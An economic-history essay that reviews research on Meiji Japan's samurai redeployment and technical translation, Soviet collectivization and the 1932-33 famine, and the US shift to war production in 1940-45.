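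6. Support the rest for a limited time. Until 1890 the government made commercial loans to former samurai. Of 342 state-backed ventures in one survey, 46 percent did well financially, 35 percent had mixed results and 19 percent lost money.

Many authoritarian governments instead buy off old elites with rents, which are income that recipients do not have to produce anything for, such as pensions, monopolies or posts that involve little work. These payments must continue as long as the elite is dangerous, and they use up money and offices that could go to schools or railways. Redeployment ended the samurai's claim as a class, and new income went mainly to people who did a job or ran a business. The government concentrated on samurai with money or administrative skill, since they were the ones who could have led a successful revolt. It separated them from their old patrons and did not offer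 them the army as a refuge.

The two policies overlapped somewhat. Pensions and peerages bought off the lords, and Yamada describes the loans as a cheaper form of the same thing. The main difference is that the loans ended. By one estimate, more than half of samurai households eventually earned an income from the state or from business, but a large minority may not have. It is also hard to tell how much redeployment contributed to the calm, since the lords' debts and the new army would have discouraged revolt too. Saigō Takamori had helped found the regime and held high office in it, yet he led the most dangerous rebellion against it.

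### Who paid

Four samurai revolts broke out within a year of the end of the stipends. The last, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, drew in more than 30,000 former samurai under Saigō. The government defeated it, partly because the rebels failed to coordinate across the old domain borders and the great majority of samurai stayed at home. Many of those who stayed at home were still ruined. Harootunian cites an official report of 1883 that describes former samurai in Okayama prefecture pulling rickshaws or going hungry. None of the 144 samurai in a land reclamation scheme there had made a satisfactory living by 1876.

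Farmers paid for much of the modernization through the land tax. Villagers rioted against conscription in 1873, and farmers in several prefectures revolted against the land tax in 1876. Early in 1877 the government cut the tax from 3 to 2.5 percent of land value, partly, Yamada argues, to stop landlords from supporting the samurai rebels. The cut did little for tenants, who paid rent to a landlord instead of the tax.

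In the 1880s the government reduced the money supply to end the inflation that had followed the rebellion. Prices of farm produce fell, but the tax was a fixed sum, so farmers had to sell more rice to pay it. Many owners of medium-sized holdings had mortgaged their land and now lost it. Poor tenants rebelled, some led by politicians who had broken with the regime. The government responded by strengthening its ties with the landlords, giving them seats on local councils and later a place in a conservative party.

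Japan had no elected national parliament until 1890, and only about 1 percent of the population could vote in the first election. The constitution also made the emperor commander of the armed forces, and the army's general staff answered to him and not to the cabinet. From 1900 only serving officers could be army or navy minister, so either service could bring down a cabinet by refusing to supply a minister. The army did this in December 1912, a few months after the emperor Meiji died. The founders had used their personal authority to keep the generals in check, but they left no institution that could do so after them. In the 1930s civilian governments could not stop the army from expanding its war in China.

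### Translating the Industrial Revolution

The reforms of the 1870s did not make Japan noticeably richer at first. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) reports that income per person grew only 0.6 percent a year from 1870 to 1883, though it also gives the end date as 1885. In 1883 farm goods and raw materials still made up 80 percent of exports. Over the next 13 years the share of manufactured goods tripled to around 60 percent, where it stayed until the Second World War. None of the 36 other countries and colonies in the paper's trade data had a comparable rise between 1880 and 1910.

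Their explanation is that Japanese entrepreneurs could now read how to make things. In 1870, 84 percent of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. Japanese had no words for the new machines, and translators needed to agree on the same ones. The shogun's government had set up a translation institute soon after the American warships came, and its staff coined terms from Chinese characters. The word for telegraph, *denshin*, combines the characters for "electric" and "message". About 100 new words entered Japanese each year before the 1860s, and more than 1,000 a year after a large English–Japanese dictionary appeared in 1871.

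Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, because a rival could paraphrase the finished book and sell it, so the state did most of the translating. Juhász and colleagues found that 74 percent of the people they could identify who translated a technical book between 1870 and 1885 had worked for the government. Japanese translators had translated 8 Western technical books by 1860 and 608 by 1900. The government also hired about 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, because some skills can only be learned from a person who has them.

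To test whether the books mattered, the researchers needed to know which industries had the most to learn. They collected 460 English-language technical manuals, sorted them by industry and compared their vocabulary with summaries of the British patents of 1780–1852. If P is a list of how often each word or two-word phrase occurs in the patents, with rarer ones given more weight, and M is the same list for an industry's manuals, then the industry's patent relevance is:

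relevance = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists word by word and adds the results, and the bottom adjusts for their length. The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use all words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest at 0.146, while charcoal, lead and spices scored 0.01 or less. The measure does not depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate, so it cannot simply reflect officials' guesses about which industries would succeed.

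Among 71 Japanese industries, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and the late 1900s in those with patent relevance one standard deviation higher, and productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster. The pattern was similar but weaker in regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages, and mostly reversed in poorer regions.

The researchers then measured Japanese export growth from 1875 to a series of later years. Up to 1880, exports from the most patent-relevant industries grew more slowly than others, as they did in the rest of Asia. By 1890 there was no clear relationship between patent relevance and growth, and from 1895 the most patent-relevant industries grew significantly faster. This timing counts against explanations based on something Japan had all along, such as coal or a habit of schooling.

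### What the patent test leaves open

The test compares industries with one another, so it cannot show how much of Japan's total growth came from translation. Patent relevance accounts for only about 11 percent of the differences in export growth among Japanese industries. Its use of timing is also less decisive than it seems, because a great deal changed in Japan in the same few years:

| Measure, from Juhász and colleagues | Earlier | Later |
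|---|---|---|
| Technical books in Japanese in the national library | 706 (1880) | 2,823 (1890) |
| Boys in elementary school | 58% (1879) | 91% (1890) |
| Girls in elementary school | 23% (1879) | 72% (1890) |
| Manufactured goods as a share of exports | 20% (1883) | about 60% (1896) |

Anything else that arrived in the 1880s and helped textile mills more than charcoal burners would produce the same result. Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than the researchers suggest. They infer from the high literacy of army conscripts in 1909 that most young men could have read a technical book by the 1880s, but those conscripts were born around 1889.

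Books alone do not easily explain the growth of cotton spinning, the industry with the most to gain from British patents. In 1878 the government began building model mills and reselling British machinery on easy terms, but the industry struggled for a decade. *Knowledge Diffusion and Industry Growth* (Braguinsky 2015) traces each firm's technical knowledge to individual engineers and finds that the industry succeeded once it had engineers with the right training and competition that drove out badly run mills. The paper gives a similar case from the American dye industry after the First World War, where firms with full access to German patents could not match German producers until Du Pont hired German chemists. Because Japan's engineers had to read the manuals, the effect of the translations is hard to separate from that of the engineers.

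Most of the new institutions did not impress investors. Sussman and Yafeh (1998), in *Institutions, Reforms, and Country Risk*, studied the yields on Japanese government bonds in London from 1870 to 1914. The extra interest that Japan paid for being a risky borrower fell over the period, but investors did not respond immediately to the creation of modern institutions such as a central bank or a constitution. According to Juhász and colleagues, the published version of the study found that only the land tax reform and the adoption of the gold standard mattered to investors. However, bond prices reflect the chance of repayment, not industrial progress, so a constitution could be worth a lot to a country even if foreign lenders did not react when it was proclaimed.

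In recent income estimates, Broadberry and others date the start of Japan's convergence on Britain to 1890 and attribute it to manufacturing productivity. Juhász and colleagues cite these estimates in support of their translation argument. The date fits that argument, but it would also fit reforms that took some 15 to 20 years to work, a normal delay by the standards of steam or electricity. Britain was also easier to catch up with than the United States, and Japan fell further behind the United States over 1870–1913 as a whole.

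The Meiji government, too, built on what already existed. Atsumi and Bernhofen stress that Japan under the Tokugawa had large money exchangers, a futures market for rice and a capital of over a million people by 1720. Kyoto's weavers got nearly all their raw silk from abroad until 1683, but less than 2 percent by 1747. When the ports reopened, silk became Japan's main export. Small private schools called *terakoya* had taught commoners to read and count, which helps explain how 54 percent of boys were in school by 1875, three years after schooling became compulsory. Some domains had already let capable low-ranking samurai run economic reforms. Those men led the new government and extended this local practice to the whole country, so part of the change after 1868 was less sudden than it looks.

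### Qing China under the same threat

China came under Western pressure before Japan did. Britain defeated the Qing dynasty in the Opium War of 1839–1842, which alarmed Japanese reformers a decade before Commodore Perry's warships reached Japan. Foreign pressure alone therefore cannot explain Japan's reforms, though Japan had the advantage of seeing what had happened to China. At first, reformers in both countries had similar ideas about how to respond. The Japanese reformer Sakuma Shōzan wanted "Eastern morality, Western technology", and Qing officials of the 1860s wanted Chinese learning as the basis and Western learning for practical use.

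In *Ideology and Economic Change*, an unfinished draft, Ma and Rubin (2023) attribute the difference between Japan and China to the structure of the two states. In Japan's divided system, some domains could break with the official view of the world while others held on to it. China's centralized bureaucracy had an interest in defending its own official view and could explain away most bad news, but not the loss of a naval war to Japan in 1894–95. China then began to borrow from the Meiji reforms. The account is plausible, but a comparison of two countries cannot confirm it. Japan's small domains could also turn against reform, as in Mito, an early model, where upper-ranking samurai forced out the reforming lord.

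Japan and China differed at least as much in state capacity. By 1884 Japan collected about eight times as much tax per person as China, according to Juhász and colleagues. Japan spent 11 percent of its budget on education in 1880, so copying its school policy alone would have used up nearly all of China's revenue. China did adopt machinery, but by 1910 its textile mills produced only 66 to 79 percent as much per unit of capital as British ones, compared with 96 to 98 percent in Japan.

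Japan exported its methods, partly by conquest. In colonial Korea, officials pensioned off the aristocrats and gave them new technology and access to the Japanese market as rice producers, which Yamada regards as a second case of elite redeployment. Taiwan had no comparable elite to displace. The translation policy also had admirers after 1945. Park Chung Hee, who took power in South Korea in 1961, and the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai both funded large programmes to collect and publish foreign technical knowledge. Park had graduated from a Japanese military academy, and Zhou had studied in Japan in his youth.

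In 1950 about 70,000 technical books were available in Japanese, about 1,000 in Chinese and fewer than 100 in Korean. South Korea's income and its technical publishing began to rise quickly at about the same time, although Park changed many other policies too. China had more than 30,000 technical books by the early 1960s, but its growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution for the delay, and conclude that technical knowledge in a country's own language may be necessary for industrialization but is not sufficient. China's experience supports the claim that it is not sufficient, but necessity is harder to establish because a single country that industrialized without such books would disprove it.

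## Soviet forced industrialization and collectivization, 1928 to 1940

The Soviet government took resources for industrialization from the peasants by force, whereas the Meiji government had compensated the samurai, a far smaller group, when it ended their incomes. Joseph Stalin, who had won control of the Communist Party by 1928, wanted to overtake the advanced capitalist economies in industrial output per head as quickly as possible. The first Five-Year Plan, a set of production targets for the whole economy, began that year. Farming still produced about half of the country's output, so the food for new factory workers and the money for foreign machines had to come mostly from the villages.

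### How grain paid for factories

Under the New Economic Policy, which Lenin announced in 1921, peasants could sell grain to private traders or state companies, which had to offer prices that peasants would accept. From 1923, however, manufactured goods were expensive compared with food, so peasants sold less grain and ate more of it themselves. *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2014) describes how Stalin abandoned voluntary trade in 1927. Officials gave each village a quota of grain to deliver at a price set by the state, and demanded more from the more prosperous peasants, known as kulaks. Townspeople could buy goods cheaply on ration cards, while peasants had to pay much higher "commercial" prices for manufactured goods.

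The state exported grain to pay for industrial equipment. The same economists write in a column for the website VoxEU that Stalin's government also expected rural poverty to drive peasants into the towns.

Peasants could still hide grain, and officials had 25 million households to search. In late 1929 the government began forcing peasants into collective farms, where they gave up their land, animals and tools and worked together. The harvest went into a shared granary, and the state took its share first. Naumenko points out in *Stalin's Famine* that officials could search one granary more easily than a hundred homes, so the state could in effect tax surplus grain at 100 percent. In March 1930 alone, 1.4 million peasants took part in more than 6,500 riots. The government put the riots down and exiled about two million people as kulaks, many of them among the most productive farmers. By the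 summer of 1932 more than 60 percent of rural households belonged to collectives.

In industry, the government judged managers by whether they met ambitious output targets, not by profit, and it covered the losses of firms that overspent. Firms therefore hired and built far more than private owners would have. The state built the Magnitogorsk steelworks and the Gorky car plant in these years. Prices no longer determined how much firms produced. They still mattered somewhat, because most plans were in rubles, and ministries and firms bargained over contracts.

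### How many peasants moved

Income per person rose 80 percent between 1928 and 1940, while investment doubled as a share of output. The share of workers in farming fell from 74 to 54 percent over the same years, according to the working paper by Cheremukhin and colleagues. In their 2014 draft, that share fell by 24.7 percentage points between 1928 and 1939.

Estimates of the starting point also vary. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich 2024), a research survey, puts farming's share of workers in 1928 at 87 percent, citing the final version of the same team's work. There was no census in 1928, so researchers have to combine the 1926 census with employment records. The working paper's assumption that farm workers spent a tenth of their time on industrial jobs probably explains much of the difference. Reducing 87 percent by a tenth gives 78 percent, which accounts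 for about two thirds of the gap. Different employment records may explain the rest.

The choice matters a great deal for estimates of what industrialization could achieve. Sergei Guriev, one of the four economists, gives a simple calculation in an interview, Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* Imagine an economy of 100 workers producing 100 units of output. The 87 farm workers produce 48 units, or 0.55 each, and the other 13 produce 52 units, or 4 each. If 20 workers move from farms to factories and everyone's productivity stays the same, the change in output is:

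20 × (52 / 13) − 20 × (48 / 87) = 80 − 11 = 69

Output rises by 69 percent without any new technology. If 74 workers count as farm workers instead of 87, the other 26 produce only 2 units each, and the same move raises output by 27 percent. Much of the apparent potential depends on how many part-time peasants count as farm workers.

### Why the gain was smaller

The calculation also assumes that a peasant who enters a factory immediately produces as much as the workers already there. On that assumption, if 24.7 percent of workers moved, as in the 2014 draft, output should have risen by about 85 percent. In that draft, income per person grew 4.4 percent a year from 1928 to 1939, or about 61 percent in all, even though the country was also investing heavily in new machines and buildings.

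The shortfall came from falling productivity. According to the working paper, total factor productivity (TFP) fell 19 percent in farming between 1928 and 1932, and 33 percent in the rest of the economy between 1928 and 1933. Peasants had slaughtered or neglected the animals they were about to lose, and the number of horses fell by 42 percent between 1929 and 1932. Grain seizures disrupted crop rotation and removed peasants' reason to grow more than their families could eat. Factories took in large numbers of inexperienced workers, the political police arrested engineers, and industry had to divert resources into tractors to replace the lost horses.

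By 1940, farm productivity had returned to its tsarist trend, but productivity in the rest of the economy was still well below its own. This counts against the "Big Push" theory, which holds that a country can escape poverty if the state invests in many industries at once, because each new factory creates customers for the others. If the theory explained Soviet growth, industrial productivity should have risen as the factories multiplied.

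### Was Stalin necessary?

The British economic historian Alec Nove asked in 1962 whether Russia could have industrialized without Stalin's policies. The two main modern answers come from Robert Allen and Cheremukhin's team.

Allen's *Farm to Factory* (2003) presents the Soviet Union as one of the most successful developing economies of the twentieth century. Allen argues that state direction produced growth in "an economy that would have stagnated if left to its own devices". His simulation divides the economy into farming, producer goods such as machines, and consumer goods. He changed its rules to compare collectivized farming with a market in grain. According to Guriev, the model is more detailed than the one Guriev's team built, but Allen fixed in advance how the economy divided capital between sectors and how readily peasants moved to town. Allen's results therefore depend partly on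 those assumptions.

Cheremukhin and colleagues use two sectors, farming and everything else, and let people in the model choose how much to consume and save. They then measure how far the real economy was from a market without obstacles. They call each gap a wedge, and the most important one concerns labour:

labour wedge = consumption part × production part × mobility part

Each part of the wedge equals 1 in a perfectly competitive market. The consumption part rises when people cannot buy the goods they want, the production part when firms pay workers less than their output is worth, and the mobility part when factory wages exceed farm wages. The wedge averaged 11.5 in tsarist Russia, as if the state had put a tax of 1,050 percent on moving labour into industry. The production part was the largest, which the economists take as a sign of monopoly. Separate evidence supports this reading,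 since wages in 1913 came to less than 20 percent of the value factories added, compared with a normal 60 to 70 percent.

In the 2014 draft, the shrinking of this production part explains nearly all of the Soviet shift out of farming and the growth. Output targets pushed factories to expand where a monopolist would have held back. But the measure compares industry with farming, so it also shrinks when collective farms pay peasants less than they produce. The model therefore cannot fully separate better use of factories from harsher treatment of peasants.

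This approach also has fixed assumptions. The tsarist comparison assumes that Russia never reforms and has no further wars or revolutions. Guriev concedes that the model leaves out workers' skills. It also treats the population as one average consumer, so it doesn't distinguish starving peasants from city workers on rations.

The 2013 version of the working paper estimates that people lost the equivalent of 24 percent of their consumption in 1928–1940 because of Stalin's policies. Over their lifetimes, people born in 1940 would have gained 16 percent, while those born in 1928 would have lost 1 percent. More than half of the short-run loss, 14 of the 24 percentage points, came from the country's small capital stock in 1928, which was the result of war and revolution rather than the Five-Year Plans. The estimates leave out both the harm done by repression and the benefit of the arms that helped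 defeat Germany.

The team compared the Soviet record with several alternatives, and another economist, Korolev, has estimated one by a different method:

| Alternative path | Result |
|---|---|
| Tsarist obstacles and productivity trends continue | The Soviet economy comes out slightly ahead by 1940 |
| Tsarist economy without monopolies | Income per person in 1940 about 50 percent above the actual Soviet level |
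| Japanese policies and productivity growth | People born in 1928 about 31 percent better off |
| New Economic Policy with tsarist productivity growth | About as good as the actual path |
| New Economic Policy with Japanese productivity growth | People about 20 percent better off |
| No revolution in 1917 (Korolev) | Income in the 1930s generally below the actual Soviet level |

Japan's economy had obstacles similar to Russia's before the First World War, but it reduced some of them between the wars, and its industrial productivity grew faster. The simulation applies those improvements to Russia with no account of how a Russian government would have achieved them. It therefore shows that a better path was possible, but not that Russia would have taken it.

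Guriev says in the interview that the Soviet economy outperformed the tsarist trend "only slightly", while the survey he later co-wrote concludes that it did not outperform reasonable versions of that trend. Either way, any gain over the trend is too small to support strong conclusions. Korolev predicted Russia's path from those of countries whose economies had moved with Russia's before 1917. His estimate gives Allen some support, but the results for the 1930s depend heavily on how he set up the calculation.

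Allen and his critics agree that collectivization did great harm and that continuing the New Economic Policy without it would probably have worked better. They disagree about whether the Five-Year Plans did better than the tsarist regime would have done, which is a lower standard than the New Economic Policy.

Household living standards also provide little evidence in favor of the plans. Early Western studies found that consumption per head did not return to its 1928 level until the late 1940s or early 1950s. Allen was more optimistic, but Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that later work criticizes his estimate of how much food was left for people to eat. One study of Soviet household surveys found that farm families ate 20 percent fewer calories in 1937 than in the mid-1920s.

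### The famine of 1932 and 1933

Estimates of famine deaths range from 5 million to 10.8 million. The range is wide because local offices failed to register many deaths. Ukraine lost 2.6 to 3.9 million people. Kazakhstan lost 1 to 1.5 million, a larger share of its population than any other Soviet republic.

Historians long disagreed about whether there was enough food. Official harvest figures were too high, so Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, estimated the harvest from the grain the state had collected, which officials had counted directly. They divided that amount by the share of the harvest it represented, which was given in a secret planning report. The percentages in the table are calculated from the amounts in tons.

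| Ukraine | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain harvest (million tons) | 23.2 | 16.8 | 9.1 |
| Taken by the state (million tons) | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Share taken | 33% | 43% | 46% |

The state took less grain in 1932 than in 1931, but a larger share of a much smaller harvest. Rural Ukraine kept about 0.5 kilograms of grain per person per day, compared with an estimated need of 0.78. If the state had taken nothing, villagers would have had 1.01 kilograms. Divided among everyone in the republic, including townspeople, Ukraine's harvest would have provided 0.79 kilograms. This is barely above the estimated need, and losses of about 5 percent in transport and storage would have reduced it to slightly below. But the official standard was generous because it allowed for heavy work, not only survival. The other republics could have had about 1 kilogram per person per day without Ukrainian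 grain. Naumenko adds that the Soviet harvest of 1932 was almost twice that of 1921 and similar to that of 1936, and no mass starvation followed the 1936 harvest.

Scholars disagree about why Ukrainians died at such high rates. The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft argued that Ukraine was a grain region with bad weather and that Soviet policy had no bias against its people. Markevich and colleagues tested this with data from 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, comparing provinces that had similar harvests and urban shares but different shares of ethnic Ukrainians. Their estimates imply that the state took 18 percentage points more of the harvest from an entirely Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians, and that the 1933 death rate was higher by about 51 per 1,000, compared with a normal rate of about 21 per 1,000.

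The same pattern appeared among districts inside a single province and among Ukrainians living in Russia. It did not appear among other minorities on average or in the famine of 1892, so a lasting feature of Ukrainian farming or culture is an unlikely cause. The harvest did not predict deaths. These results are strong evidence against the view that Ukrainians died only because of where they lived.

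In the published version, bias explains 77 percent of famine deaths in the three republics and 92 percent in Ukraine. The researchers calculated these figures by removing the effect of the Ukrainian share from their equation, which reduced predicted famine deaths in the three republics from 2.26 million to 0.51 million. Unequal grain collection accounts for about half of the effect of bias. The percentages are less certain than the existence of the bias, because no records of deaths by ethnic group exist and the equation predicts only 1.51 million famine deaths in Ukraine, well below demographers' estimates.

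This evidence does not prove that Stalin planned the famine, and historians have found no order to starve Ukrainians. The grain targets published in 1928 already left Ukrainian areas less grain than other areas with the same production target, but they assumed harvests large enough to feed everyone. Markevich and colleagues leave open when the leadership decided to let people die, but hold it responsible regardless of the timing. Naumenko cannot tell from the statistics whether the bias came from Moscow or from local officials, though she notes that Moscow set the targets and decided how strictly to enforce them.

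### Why the mistakes went uncorrected

News of starvation reached Moscow after the poor harvest of 1931, but the government did not reduce its demands for grain. Hungry peasants then ate their seed, which made the next harvest smaller. The leaders' ignorance was part of the problem, but they also refused to believe what they heard.

In the summer of 1932 party committees in about 50 Ukrainian districts objected to the grain quotas. Stalin wrote to his deputy Lazar Kaganovich that the government "could lose Ukraine". In December the party leadership accused Ukrainian nationalists in the party and local government of sabotaging grain collection, and ordered the authorities to crush resistance. When villages missed their quotas, the state seized other food, cut off supplies of manufactured goods, deported peasants and arrested local officials. An official who reported truthfully that a village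 had no grain could therefore look like a saboteur. The true figures were in the planning report that Markevich and colleagues used, but it went only to the most senior officials, so no newspaper, scientist or opposition party could use it to challenge the policy.

The ban on food trade removed another source of information. In a market, hunger raises the price of grain, and merchants bring more to the places where prices are highest. Under collectivization, a village that offered to sell grain would have revealed a surplus, and the state would have taken more from it the next time.

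Peasants could not easily escape either. In January 1933 the government closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to fleeing peasants, and that year it also introduced a passport system to slow the flight to the towns. Markevich and colleagues found that famine death rates were 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower just across the border in Russia. They conclude that the restrictions raised the number of deaths, because such a sharp difference should not have occurred if people had been free to move. Their estimate does not show by how much, because the difference disappears once they account for the smaller share of Ukrainians on the Russian side. Flight would also have shown Moscow which districts had run out of food.

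The government changed course after the famine had killed millions. It tied grain quotas to the area each farm had to sow, which made them more predictable, and it let peasants keep small plots and animals and sell what remained after taxes. National death rates returned to normal in 1934, and rationing had ended by 1935. The government took about two years to change course after the first reports of starvation. British towns took far longer, 40 years, to deal with poor sanitation, but famine kills people much faster than poor sanitation does.

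The government hid the scale of the famine deaths even after the famine ended. The census of January 1937 counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than Soviet leaders had led the public to expect. The government annulled the results and arrested the statisticians in charge, which showed other officials that they could be arrested for reporting an accurate count.

The police executed about 765,000 people for political reasons in 1937 and 1938, and in 1940 the government made it a crime to change jobs without permission. Until then, workers' freedom to leave a bad employer had been one of the few market signals left in Soviet industry. China later modelled its grain collection on the Soviet system and had its own famine in 1959–1961.

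## The United States economy turned to war production, 1940 to 1945

The United States shifted about two fifths of its output to the war within three years. Unlike the Soviet government a decade earlier, it did so without taking food from its own people. The table shows defence spending as a rounded share of GDP, from the official national accounts. It also shows the government's estimate of munitions output, which *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) reproduces.

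| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence spending as a share of GDP | 2% | 11% | 31% | 42% | 42% |
| Munitions output (billions of dollars, at 1943 costs) | 2.8 | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |

From 1940 to 1942, munitions output doubled about every seven months. Aircraft output rose from 6,086 in 1940 to 19,433 in 1941 and 96,318 in 1944, an average of one every five and a half minutes that year (Field 2018, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*). Eighteen shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships, cargo ships of a single standard design. The country also built 31 aircraft carriers and 302 destroyers.

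### The two years before Pearl Harbor

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war in December 1941, but preparation had begun in 1939. President Franklin Roosevelt appointed a board that August to plan mobilization, then dissolved it in November after it recommended putting one all-powerful agency in charge. In May 1940, as Germany overran France, he called for 50,000 planes. Factories built nearly twice that many in 1944 alone, though some economists had thought 50,000 was beyond the country's capacity. Orders from Britain and other allies expanded fighter production in 1940 and 1941. Field notes that by the time of Pearl Harbor, manufacturers had designed every aircraft that mattered in the war, and all but four had flown.

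The Depression had left workers and factories idle. In 1939 unemployment was 11.3 percent, and another 5.9 percent of the labour force worked on government relief projects. But unemployment averaged 6 percent in 1941, so much of the slack had gone before the largest increase in output. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate*, doubts that slack was much of an advantage, because a busy factory already has managers and a trained workforce and can change products quickly once someone else bears the risk.

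Carmakers did not want to change products while civilian sales were booming. In 1939 they had used 18 percent of the country's steel and 80 percent of its rubber. They argued that only a small part of their plant could make weapons, which proved wrong. In August 1941 they agreed to modest production cuts. After Pearl Harbor the government banned sales of new cars from January 1, 1942, and production from February 22. Only buyers with a permit could get the 520,000 unsold cars that dealers held. Production resumed in October 1945.

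### Contracts, priorities and prices

The government persuaded companies to convert mainly by removing their risk. It financed more than 65 percent of the roughly $26 billion spent on new war facilities. Typically, the government owned the factories and private firms ran them. Firms that built their own could quickly deduct the cost from their taxable income.

Many contracts were cost-plus, meaning the government repaid a firm's audited costs and added a fee. This let firms start making unfamiliar products without knowing what they would cost, but gave them little reason to keep costs down. The government therefore renegotiated contracts afterwards and recovered about $3 billion, according to *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020). The government preferred fixed prices for products with known costs.

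Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 under Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears. The Board inherited a system of priority ratings, under which manufacturers had to complete higher-rated contracts first. Officials gave top ratings to nearly every contract, since nobody would blame them for rating one too high, and contractors passed the ratings on to their suppliers. Each time the government added a higher rating, officials overused it too. The military also kept the right to place orders without the Board's approval, so the Board could not limit total orders.

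The War Production Board eventually adopted the Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, to ration scarce metals. Each agency that bought munitions told the Board how much steel, copper and aluminium it needed. The Board compared these requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a monthly allotment. The agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed shares on to subcontractors. Each share came with a number that worked as a ration ticket at the mill. An agency that asked for more metal than it received had to cut its programme.

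The government also controlled what civilians paid. War spending was raising workers' incomes while shops had fewer goods to sell, and officials feared that prices and wages would push each other up. The Office of Price Administration set maximum prices, while another agency controlled wages. Unions and employers promised to avoid strikes and lockouts. With price limits alone, goods would have gone to whoever queued longest, so the government rationed many of them with coupons. Higher taxes covered almost half the cost of the war, and borrowing and newly created money covered the rest.

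Evasion of price controls grew as the war went on. Candy bars shrank, landlords put off repairs and a black market in meat developed. Some manufacturers of goods such as clothing stopped making their cheapest lines, so poorer families had to buy more expensive ones at the official price.

### The Controlled Materials Plan came late

Historians long credited the Plan with the success of war production, mainly because munitions output nearly doubled between 1942, before the Plan, and 1943, when it took effect. Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that yearly totals are too coarse to test this claim, because the Plan became compulsory only in July 1943. Monthly figures show that munitions output had by then reached 86 percent of its wartime peak.

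Statistical tests show that output growth sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Ammunition was the only category whose growth sped up again in between, in February 1943, two months before the trial period of the Controlled Materials Plan. The metal shortages had mostly eased. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, and agencies left part of their allotments unused, which they would not have done if the metals had still been hard to get.

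The Plan might have had an effect before it began, once firms knew it was coming. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think this unlikely, because few people trusted the Board's announcements by then, and firms that expected rationing had a reason to hoard. Their estimates of the Plan's effect on growth are mostly positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so a small benefit remains possible. Such a benefit would not be a success for detailed planning, since the Plan covered three metals and replaced a scheme that covered a long list of materials.

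They attribute the slow start to the time it takes to build factories, and Rockoff's examples fit this explanation. A government committee chose a type of synthetic rubber in September 1942, and a plant making a key ingredient was running by May 1943. Builders received contracts for an oil pipeline from Texas in July 1942, and oil was flowing by the following February. But neither paper measures construction times across the whole economy, so this explanation is less well tested than the case against the Plan.

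Both papers compare the mobilization to the California gold rush of 1849, when high rewards drew people in without anyone directing them. Company profits after tax rose about 40 percent between 1939 and 1942. The comparison explains the speed of the response but understates the role of the government, which was the main customer, owned many of the factories and had banned the most profitable alternatives.

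### Did the war make industry more productive?

The economist Robert Gordon argues that the war raised American productivity permanently because manufacturers learned efficient methods under pressure and did not forget them afterwards.

Field tests this with growth accounting for manufacturing, giving capital a weight of 0.3 and labour 0.7. He compares 1941, before full mobilization, with 1948, when factories were making civilian goods again and unemployment was only 3.8 percent.

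| Manufacturing, percent a year | 1929–1941 | 1941–1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.43 | 1.98 |
| Labour | 1.22 | 1.94 |
| Capital | 1.11 | 3.90 |
| Total factor productivity (TFP) | 3.25 | −0.55 |

From 1941 to 1948, output grew 1.98 percent a year, less than the combined contributions of capital (0.3 × 3.90 = 1.17 points) and labour (0.7 × 1.94 = 1.36 points). Productivity in the private economy outside farming still rose 1.29 percent a year, mostly in shops, wholesalers, railways and utilities, which had received little new capital during the war.

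Manufacturing TFP grew again after 1948, by about 1.5 percent a year until 1973, less than half its pace in the 1930s. Field concludes that the war interrupted progress. Carmakers, for instance, stopped design work on new models for 30 months. Gordon's supporters could reply that manufacturing would have done even worse without the war. Comparing productivity at two dates can't rule that out.

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) found large productivity gains in the aircraft industry, using monthly reports from 61 plants that made 83 models. Earlier researchers had noticed that plants needed fewer hours per plane as they built more planes, and called this learning by doing. But the military also sent more orders to plants that were already productive, so high output could be a result of productivity rather than its cause.

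Ilzetzki solved this by using changes in military strategy. A decision to buy more bombers raised orders at every bomber plant, efficient or not. He therefore predicted each plant's orders for a model from the output of other plants that made the same broad type of aircraft. In the average plant, 1 percent more demand raised TFP by about a third of a percent. The gain over the following year was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that already had little spare machinery or labour. These plants switched from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, sent work to outside suppliers and had less trouble with absenteeism.

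Lafond and colleagues asked how much of the fall in costs came from experience, meaning the total number of units made so far, and how much would have come with time anyway. In ordinary markets the two are hard to separate, because production tends to grow steadily as the years pass. During the war it rose steeply, levelled off and fell. Their basic equation is:

growth of unit cost = −a − b × growth of experience

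Here *a* is the rate at which costs fall with time alone, and *b* measures how strongly they respond to experience. Time accounted for 33 percent of the fall in labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles, 60 percent of the fall in the cost of 523 military products, and 54 percent of the fall in contract prices. The split between time and experience is roughly even, but the effect of experience on contract prices disappears when the researchers let each category of purchases follow its own time trend.

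These findings are compatible because Ilzetzki and Lafond's team studied weapons while factories were making them, whereas Field compared all manufacturing before and after the war. Most of the weapons went out of production in 1945. People may still have known how to build thousands of bombers a month, but there was no longer demand for them. Aircraft, ships and other transport equipment apart from cars rose from 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 percent in 1944, then fell back to 2.7 percent by 1948.

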